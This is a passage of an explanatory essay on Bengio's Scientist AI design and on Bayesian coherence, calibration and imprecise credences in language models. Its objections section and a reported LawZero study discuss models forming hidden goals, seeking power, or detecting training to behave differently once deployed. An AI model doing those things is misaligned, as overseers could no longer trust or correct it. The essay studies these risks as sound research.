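They expect C to be small because training contains no signal about the consequences of answers. But nobody can compute R or C directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses would refute a low estimate of R, but finding none wouldn't prove it right. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor.

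### Gaps in the design

Contextualisation is the largest practical gap, because Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Even their examples leave the boundary between factual records and communication acts unclear. They reserve factual records for measurements, computations and proofs, and treat scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. Yet they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a factual record, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are conclusions drawn from many measurements, so somebody would have to decide which well-supported theories qualify as factual records.

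Mistakes in this step could be serious, because conditioning on a factual record gives that record a probability of 1, and under the rule of conditionalisation no later evidence can lower that probability. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors. They suggest checking data quality, and having the system be more uncertain and withhold more answers where safety is at stake.

A Predictor that matched Pₙ perfectly could also be badly wrong about the world. In the bank example, a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would give a posterior of about 0.03 instead of 0.25 from the same two statements. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor "honest" if it reports the posterior without regard to the effects of its answer, so both answers would count as honest. Missing or unrepresentative data could cause similar errors.

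Limited computation also causes error. No computer can average over every possible latent statement, so the Explainer has to select a few, and it may miss an important one. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins when the approximation is poor, but choosing a margin requires estimating the approximation error, which they leave to future work.

A developer also could not simply adapt an existing chatbot, because the design does not start from a pre-trained language model. However, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning such a model on contextualised data as an experiment to see whether this improves safety and accuracy.

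### Objections

Bengio and colleagues argue that training never rewards the Predictor for making its forecasts come true, so it can forecast the effects of its answers without having learned to choose answers for those effects. This is their response to a common worry that almost any goal, including accurate prediction, gives a very capable AI system a reason to seek power or influence events. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which would make a long-term plan harder to carry out.

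A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, doubts that this is enough. The commenter argues that a powerful system that generates hypotheses about the world will probably generate some about itself, and that the equivalent of persistent goals could arise wherever its model of the world is wrong. The first point holds in the 2026 design, which requires the Predictor to model its own published answers. The safety bound addresses the second point, but it is only as strong as the argument that C and R are low.

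Another objection is that a system's answers may not reflect what it has learned. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Similarly, researchers have found that current models' activations contain information about their accuracy that their stated confidence leaves out. Bengio and colleagues propose a partial solution in which the Explainer states its reasons in ordinary sentences, the Predictor assigns probabilities to those sentences, and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with the conclusion. They acknowledge that the network could still contain information that no sentence expresses.

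According to *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which summarizes a talk by Bengio, such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie, and people could trust it when it expressed high confidence. The 2026 paper proves a weaker claim, because its guarantee allows confident mistakes on rare questions and depends on the assumption that the Predictor converges to Pₙ.

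*Lorxus's Shortform* questions whether there is always a unique correct probability to report. A question may be vague, the necessary data may be missing, or the forecast may affect the outcome, as with the bank. The 2026 paper handles the last case by treating publication as an action and calculating the probability of closure for each forecast the system might publish. It handles missing data by defining the target relative to a particular prior and dataset, which gives a single number but leaves open why that prior is the right one.

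Vague questions are harder. "The bank is in trouble" might mean that it is insolvent or only that it is short of cash. The design requires the Predictor to treat this ambiguity as uncertainty, so its answer also depends on the probability it assigns to each reading. Two users who mean different things would get the same number, which might suit neither. Lorxus also doubts that the latent variables would correspond to anything people can understand. The 2026 design requires them to be statements in natural language, mathematics or code, so this doubt now mainly concerns whether the statements have their ordinary meaning.

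*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another response to the earlier work, argues that Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failure as AI agents, and that the method for building it would fall short in practice and in theory. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues limit their safety claim to the Predictor. They allow a scaffold to search databases, run code or call an AI agent, and the resulting system may well pursue goals. They argue that people could at least see those goals by inspecting the code, but they leave the safety of such systems to later work.

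### Experiments so far and proposed tests

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero has published work on existing language models, including a study of whether they recognise dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network) and random noise when either is applied to their activations. Developers have used dropout during training, so a model that recognised it might be able to tell it was being trained. The study bears on whether a model could behave differently once deployed, but it doesn't test whether a Predictor can approximate a Bayesian posterior.

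Bengio and colleagues propose more direct tests. To check whether a Predictor distinguishes a fact from a claim about it, researchers could ask it whether the bank is insolvent and, separately, whether the investor would say it is. They could also reword or translate a question and check that the answer stays the same, or test whether the Predictor can identify when one statement contradicts or implies another. Researchers could run these tests without knowing Pₙ, but a Predictor could pass them all and still be wrong about the bank.

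## Which Bayesian idealisations remain

Scientist AI aims at the credences of an ideal Bayesian agent, which no real system can match exactly. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that language models face a more basic obstacle, because the way they turn probabilities into text guarantees incoherent answers, however large the models become.

### Goldstein's argument

When someone asks a language model how likely an event is, the model computes a probability for each answer it could write, such as "10%" or "30%". Under greedy selection it then writes the most probable answer, and under sampling it draws one at random according to these probabilities.

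Goldstein makes two assumptions about an ideally rational model:

- **Semantic coherence.** The probabilities of its answers depend on what the questions mean. For example, "yes" is as probable in answer to "Is A true?" as "no" is in answer to "Is A false?"
- **Uncertainty.** It spreads its probability over several answers to a question about how likely something is.

In an example with numbers from Goldstein, Ann and Ben are two of the candidates in an election, and the model divides its probability among three sets of estimates.

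| | Weight | Ann wins | Ben wins | Ann or Ben wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Estimates 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Estimates 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| *Most probable answer* | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| *Weighted average* | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each set of estimates is coherent. With greedy selection, the model reports 30% for Ann and 40% for Ben, because each of those answers has a weight of 0.4 and the alternatives have 0.3 each. But it also reports 30% for "Ann or Ben", because two of the sets give that answer, for a combined weight of 0.6. A bookmaker can sell the model a $100 ticket on Ann for $30 and one on Ben for $40, and buy from it a $100 ticket on "Ann or Ben" for $30. The model loses $40 whoever wins, because any payout it receives on the first two tickets equals what it owes on the third.

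A person who was unsure which estimates were right would take a weighted average of them and get the coherent answers in the last row. Goldstein's explanation is that choosing the most likely sentence about a probability is a different task from estimating the probability.

Goldstein extends the argument from bets to choices. If a model spreads its probability over several rankings of three options, it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a trader can keep charging it a small fee for each swap indefinitely. Andrews describes evidence that language models are vulnerable to these "money pumps" as well as to Dutch books, and that interventions can reduce both failures. This is compatible with Goldstein's claim that the failures can't be eliminated.

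The uncertainty assumption has some support. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* points out that several continuations of a text are usually correct at once, so a model trained to predict text has to spread probability among them. Zhu and Griffiths also found that when they repeatedly asked language models for the same probability, the answers varied most in the middle of the scale, as people's do.

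However, the assumption doesn't hold everywhere. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer five times out of five to 95% of the questions about share prices. If no answer had a probability above one half, normal sampling would produce five identical answers at most about 6% of the time. Averaging the model's answers also removed little of its incoherence, whereas in Goldstein's example averaging would remove all of it. Most of the model's incoherence must therefore have another source, probably a failure of semantic coherence. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, models that reasoned first usually wrote the correct posterior, since the calculation has one right answer and leaves little room for uncertainty.

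Goldstein replies that training penalises extreme predictions about the next word, and treats later training as irrelevant to the argument. But Damani's reward, for example, favours one number over a spread of numbers. If a model's credence in Ann's victory is 0.21, drawing its answer from 30%, 10% and 20% raises its expected Brier penalty by 0.0069 compared with always saying 21%. The incentive is small, and nobody has shown that it produces coherent answers, but it discourages the spread that the argument requires. Goldstein has shown that a model with semantically coherent, sufficiently spread-out probabilities will contradict itself, but not that every language model must have such probabilities.

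### Fixed decoding, one conversation and an external record

Greedy selection makes a model's answers repeatable without making them coherent, as the election example shows. Sampling is worse, because if the model draws its three answers independently, they add up correctly only about 17% of the time.

A program that averages the possible answers, such as the method that computes an expected confidence from digit probabilities, would do better. It would report 21%, 25% and 46%. This works only if the underlying probabilities are semantically coherent, and the program must run outside the model.

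Goldstein accepts that the argument also doesn't apply when the user asks all the questions in one conversation. Once the model has given 30% for Ann and 40% for Ben, it can add these to get 70% for "Ann or Ben". Models in earlier tests were much more coherent within one conversation than across several. But the answers can then depend on the order of the questions. If the user starts with "Ann or Ben", the most probable answer is 30%, and the model can stay coherent by giving Ann 10% and Ben 20%. Two users can therefore each get coherent answers, even though the chance of "Ann or Ben" is 70% in one conversation and 30% in the other.

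Goldstein suggests thinking of each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs. On this view, betting against two conversations is like betting against two people who disagree, neither of whom need be irrational. David Christensen has made a similar point about Dutch books that exploit one person's changes of mind over time. But Miller (2022) argues in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* that ordinary Dutch books, Dutch books over time and disagreements between equals all arise from the same kind of uncorrected fault, so there is no principled reason to count only ordinary Dutch books against an agent. Whichever view is right, conflicting credences are a problem for a company that uses the same model in thousands of conversations.

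An external record could carry one set of credences from conversation to conversation. A program might store the weights on the three sets of estimates, update them as news arrives and compute every answer from them. The system would then be coherent about the election, even if the language model alone was not. But the record covers only the propositions someone has put into it, so the system would have to rely on the model to answer a question about a new candidate. A written record that the model only reads and edits, like the one in Murphy's forecaster, doesn't guarantee coherence.

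Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim as the probability that it assents when asked whether the claim is true, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. If "yes" and its equivalents have a probability of 0.54, "no" and its equivalents 0.18, and evasive answers 0.28, the credence is 0.54/0.72 = 0.75. This method doesn't use any numbers the model writes. It also excludes phrases such as "I am quite sure", because a model's remarks about its confidence might not match its credence.

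Credences defined this way could be coherent even if the model's written percentages weren't. Goldstein objects that they would not work as beliefs, because a belief guides action by combining with desires, and a language model picks its words by their probability alone. He allows that something more like belief and desire could develop deep inside a network, but thinks the network's outputs would still be too incoherent to count as rational action. This last argument depends on how much coherence belief requires.

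### Whether approximate coherence is enough

No human is perfectly coherent, so few philosophers think beliefs require perfect coherence. Goldstein suggests that a model might meet the ordinary standard for belief if it were coherent as often as people are. A model can also fall short of ideal rationality by an amount that hardly matters to its users: GPT-OSS-120B's share-price forecasts needed changes of only about 0.2 percentage points on average to become coherent.

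The traditional Bayesian framework classifies credences only as coherent or incoherent, so it doesn't distinguish nearly coherent credences from very incoherent ones. The philosopher Julia Staffel therefore defends ways of measuring how incoherent a set of credences is. According to approximate coherentism, agents who can't be fully coherent should still come close.

Getting closer to coherence needs some benefit of its own, since approaching an unreachable ideal can be pointless. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek says Staffel shows that any incoherent agent can move its credences towards coherence in a way that is certain to make them more accurate and reduce what a bookmaker can win from it. He thinks her argument needs a small change to explain why the new credences are a better guide to action.

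*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) finds that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, for suitable measures of both, but that being more coherent is not equivalent to being more accurate. The earlier forecaster gave a bill a 75% chance of passing and a 30% chance of failing. Changing these to 72.5% and 27.5% made them more accurate whether or not the bill passed. Changing them to 10% and 90% would also make them perfectly coherent, but if the bill passed, their total squared error would be more than ten times that of the original forecasts.

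Babic argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more or less coherent depending on the data, so luck may determine which of two agents looks more rational.

The engineer's test for cracks shows how this could happen. Suppose the engineer gives a part a credence of 0.10 for "cracked" and 0.95 for "sound", which add up to 1.05, an excess of 0.05, and updates the odds of each separately. A positive result multiplies the odds of a crack by six and divides the odds of soundness by six. The credences become 0.40 and 0.76, and the excess rises to 0.16. After a negative result, the same rule would give credences of about 0.05 and 0.98, and the excess would fall to 0.02.

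Standard conditionalisation doesn't apply here because it isn't defined for incoherent credences. Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, proposes that agents avoid updating plans that increase the sure loss a bookmaker could inflict on them. One cautious policy is to repair the credences before updating. The engineer could change 0.10 and 0.95 to 0.075 and 0.925, and a positive result would then give coherent credences of 0.33 and 0.67. This is a reason to check a language model's prior for coherence before calculating a posterior from it.

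### Logical omniscience and computation

The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including truths of arithmetic that take hours to work out. A model that answers ConfidenceBench's question about square roots correctly with only 70% confidence therefore falls short of the ideal, even if it is well calibrated.

Full coherence is also hard to check. The search for Dutch books against share-price forecasts was quick because there were only four possible outcomes, but each additional independent claim doubles the number of outcomes. Hofweber and colleagues point out that even deciding whether a collection of statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" can all be true together is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

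*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners who haven't yet worked out all the consequences of what they know. It uses an imagined market in mathematical claims, where a share pays $1 if its claim is true and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's credence in that claim. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps adding to the list of proven claims.

Each trader is an efficient computer program, meaning that the time it takes to choose its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss counts as possible if nothing the prover has established so far rules it out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

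Suppose that every day the market prices a new claim that some remote digit of π is a 7, and that no efficient method can predict these digits. About a tenth of them should be 7s. If the price stayed at 0.30, a trader could sell a share every day for 30 cents and pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. By starting small and staking only part of its winnings, the trader could limit its losses while its profits kept growing. A logical inductor's market doesn't allow this, so its prices must approach 0.10, whereas an omniscient agent would give each claim a credence of 0 or 1.

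Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the standard. Their program simulates a growing number of traders with limited budgets, and each day it sets prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. The price of every claim converges, and the limiting prices are coherent. If an efficient program can list one theorem a day, the price of each theorem on the day it is listed approaches 1 as the list goes on, even if the proofs take far longer to find.

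All these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor whose prices for the first million days were replaced with random numbers would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. Meeting the standard is therefore almost no evidence that today's price is accurate. The program is also far too slow to use. Logical induction removes the demand for omniscience in principle, but someone deciding whether to trust a language model's 70% on a calculation still needs a record of how the model has done on similar ones.

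### Calibration without a prior

A forecaster can be calibrated without a prior or any theory of the subject. Whether calibration is always achievable depends on who decides the outcomes.

David Oakes proved in 1985 that every deterministic forecasting method is miscalibrated on some sequence of outcomes. An adversary who knows the method can produce such a sequence by making each event happen exactly when its forecast is below 50%. Events with forecasts below 50% then always happen and the others never do, so the forecaster's calibration error is at least 0.5.

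The adversary resembles the depositors in the Scientist AI example, who react to a published forecast about their bank. In that example, the system could look for a forecast that remained correct after publication. With the adversary, no such forecast exists, because the event's chance is 1 if the forecast is below 50% and 0 otherwise.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve calibration against an adversary by randomising its forecasts. The adversary may know the method and all past results, but must decide each outcome before seeing which forecast is drawn. A later version of the method is simpler.

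1. The forecaster uses only round numbers, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a record of what happened after each.
2. If one of the numbers has a perfect record so far, or no record at all, it uses that number.
3. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring numbers such that events have happened too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. There is always such a pair, because events can't happen too rarely after a forecast of 0% or too often after one of 100%.
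4. It picks one of the two at random, giving more weight to the number with the smaller error in its record.

Suppose a forecaster has said 40% ten times and 50% ten times. Six of the events given 40% happened, two more than expected, and four of those given 50% happened, one fewer than expected. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. If the event happens, the record for 40% gets worse and the record for 50% improves, and if it doesn't, the reverse is true. These probabilities make the two effects nearly cancel, so an adversary who chooses the outcome gains almost nothing either way. In the long run, the forecaster's calibration error falls to roughly the gap between neighbouring forecasts on the scale, and a finer scale can make that gap as small as desired.

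Randomness makes calibration possible here, although Goldstein treats random sampling as a source of irrationality. A model with greedy selection would always lose to the adversary, and ordinary sampling wouldn't be enough either, because the sampling weights have to depend on the record. The result also shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the events it predicts.

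The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian agent that forecasts a series of events, and learns each result before making the next forecast, must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. This also holds for subsets of the forecasts chosen by a rule that doesn't use future results.

That certainty doesn't contradict Oakes, because the agent gives a credence of 0 to the sequences on which it would fail. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin is fair and that its tosses are independent. It gives heads a credence of 50% before every toss and is certain that about half will be heads. If the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time, the agent's calibration error will be 0.20, and conditionalisation will never correct it, since the agent gave no credence to any other bias. An agent whose prior covered every possible bias would gradually move towards 70%.

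An ideal Bayesian's confidence in its own calibration is therefore no evidence that it is calibrated. By contrast, recalibration and training with Damani's reward both use outcomes, and neither requires anyone to identify the model's prior. But both can work only as long as future cases resemble the past ones.

### Reasoning with a model known to be false

Bayesian calculations usually assume that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true, but scientists often know that none of them is. For example, economists and climate scientists deliberately leave real causes out of their models, and no actual sequence of coin tosses is perfectly independent.

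Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

- A positive probability for a hypothesis is a degree of belief that the hypothesis is true.
- The hypothesis belongs to a larger statistical model, which contains all its rivals.
- That larger model is a strong idealisation, and people know or strongly suspect that it is false.

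Adding "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses doesn't help, because an honest agent would give it nearly all the credence, leaving almost nothing with which to compare the others. Sprenger gives up the first claim. On his suppositional account, every probability in such a calculation is conditional on the larger model. It is the credence someone would have if they supposed that one of the model's hypotheses was true.

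The account builds on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's proposal that people settle a conditional credence by supposing the condition and reasoning from there. Someone who supposes that a die is fair should give two sixes in two rolls a credence of 1/36, even if no perfectly fair die exists. The ratio formula can't always explain such credences. If an agent spreads its credence smoothly over every possible bias of a coin, each exact bias has a probability of 0, so the formula would divide by zero. But a coin with a 40% chance of heads clearly has a 16% chance of landing heads twice in a row.

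People with different priors can agree on such conditional credences. The probability of two heads in two tosses is 0.16 on the supposition that the chance of heads is 0.4, and 0.81 on the supposition that it is 0.9. Everyone who makes both suppositions should agree that two heads favour the second by a factor of about five. They may still disagree about how probable each bias was initially, which Sprenger's account leaves open by design.

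Conditional credences suit a language model well, because a user can state the supposition in the prompt. A model doesn't need to believe that Xylocorein exists to work out a posterior in ProteinWorld, since its answer is correct relative to that invented world. Bengio and colleagues need more from Scientist AI, because their argument that its answers approach the truth requires a prior that includes a correct causal model.

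The difficulty comes when somebody needs a credence about the real world. Suppose one economic model implies an 80% chance that a country's economy will grow for three years in a row, and another implies 50%. An adviser who gives them equal weight gets 65%. But if the adviser knows that both models are false, the weights can't be credences that each is true. They could express how likely each model is to be the closer of the two to the truth, but the closer model may still be wrong about growth, so the average need not be a sensible credence that the economy will grow.

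Sprenger compares the adviser to an engineer who calculates the path of a cannonball without air resistance. The engineer has to correct the result using experience and judgement, and Sprenger says it is an open question how to do this in general. The suppositional account therefore allows a system to reason when none of its hypotheses is true, but it does not fully explain how to get from "80% if this model is right" to a plain 80%.

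### Uncertain evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that makes a claim more or less probable without making it certain. If an experience changes the credence in B, the new credence in A should be

new P(A) = P(A|B) × new P(B) + P(A|not B) × new P(not B).

Suppose the engineer glimpses the result of the crack test in poor light and is 70% sure that it was positive. The credence in a crack would be 0.6 given a positive result and 0.1 given a negative one, so the new credence is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45. If the engineer were certain that the result was positive, the formula would give 0.6, so ordinary conditionalisation is a special case of it.

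The rule applies only if the glimpse doesn't change the two conditional credences. If the engineer also noticed a dent in the part, the credence in a crack given a negative result might no longer be 0.1. The rule also doesn't determine where the 70% comes from or how to combine several glimpses. If a first look leaves the engineer 70% sure of a positive result and a second leaves them 40% sure, the final credence in a crack is 0.30. In the opposite order, it is 0.45. The engineer can avoid this dependence on order by recording how much each look multiplies the odds of a positive result, since the order of multiplication makes no difference.

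Language models get uncertain evidence whenever a user writes "I think the test was positive". A model that treats this as a definite positive will return a credence of 0.6 in a crack. It could instead apply Jeffrey's rule, or conditionalise on the fact that the user wrote those words, which it can be sure of. If users write them about nine times as often after a positive result as after a negative one, the credence in a positive result rises from 0.2 to about 0.7, and the credence in a crack again comes to about 0.45. Scientist AI takes this second approach by recording who said what. Both methods need a judgement that the user's words don't supply, which is the 70% for Jeffrey's rule and the nine-to-one ratio for conditionalising.

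Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a norm of updating applies to current language models. They think it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model, whereas humans get evidence from perception or from learning from other people. In their view, editing a model's beliefs from outside involves no rational response from the model.

### Precise numbers and ranges

The standard model requires an exact credence in every proposition. Lassiter discusses a familiar objection in *Bayes nets and the dynamics of probabilistic language*. Someone who knows that two football teams are evenly matched gives each a 50% chance of winning (ignoring draws), but someone who knows nothing about either team will probably say 50% too. A single number therefore doesn't distinguish good evidence of an even match from complete ignorance.

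Some philosophers therefore represent a person's credences by a set of probability functions. For the evenly matched teams, every function in the set gives 50%. For the unknown teams, the functions cover the whole range from 0% to 100%. A language model could easily report such ranges, for instance by answering "between 40% and 60%".

But ranges have problems too. Learning a new fact can widen a range, and good rules for making decisions with ranges are hard to find. Lassiter's main objection is about learning. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias and then sees 150 heads in 300 tosses. If it started with a single prior that treats every bias as equally likely, it would now be about 95% sure that the chance of heads is between 44% and 56%.

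An agent that starts with the full range learns almost nothing. Its set includes priors equivalent to having already observed a hundred trillion tails, and after 300 tosses these still imply that heads is practically impossible. Other priors favour heads just as strongly. After the agent updates each prior separately by Bayes' theorem, its range includes every value strictly between 0% and 100%. Excluding these extreme priors would solve this, but it would also assume knowledge that the agent was supposed to lack.

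Lassiter's remedy is to give the agent credences about which of these probability functions is right. The 300 tosses then count heavily against the functions that barely respond to evidence, because those functions made the observed results very unlikely. The agent again has a precise credence, but the underlying credences about the functions still distinguish ignorance from knowledge.

Conditional credences can reveal the difference. If one of the evenly matched teams wins the first match, its chance of winning a second is still 50%. For the unknown teams, someone who initially considers every possible chance of winning equally likely should raise the winner's chance to 67%. A user could therefore learn how firm a model's 50% is by asking for its credence given a particular result, without asking for a range.

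Ranges are also hard to score. Suppose a scoring rule gives a forecast of "40% to 60%" the same penalty, *s*, whether or not the event happens, as symmetry suggests. A precise forecast of 50% has a Brier penalty of 0.25 either way, and *s* could be less than, equal to or greater than that.

- If *s* is above 0.25, saying 50% is better whatever happens, so nobody should report the range.
- If *s* is below 0.25, a forecaster whose credence is exactly 50% does better by reporting the range, and the rule no longer rewards honest precise forecasts.
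- If *s* is exactly 0.25, the rule gives no reason to prefer either report.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, prove more generally that no rule that scores each forecast with a single number can always make an honest range score strictly better than every alternative. They construct a rule that succeeds by comparing forecasts on more than one number in a fixed order of priority, but it also depends on how the forecaster makes decisions with ranges.

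The result doesn't apply to forecasts such as "There is a 90% chance that the price will be between $40 and $60". That range covers prices, and the credence is an exact 90%, so ordinary scoring rules work. But a developer who wants a model to say "somewhere between 40% and 60%" when its evidence is thin can't train it to do so honestly by substituting the range into Damani's formula. Precision is perhaps the idealisation that the usual methods of scoring and training build in most deeply.
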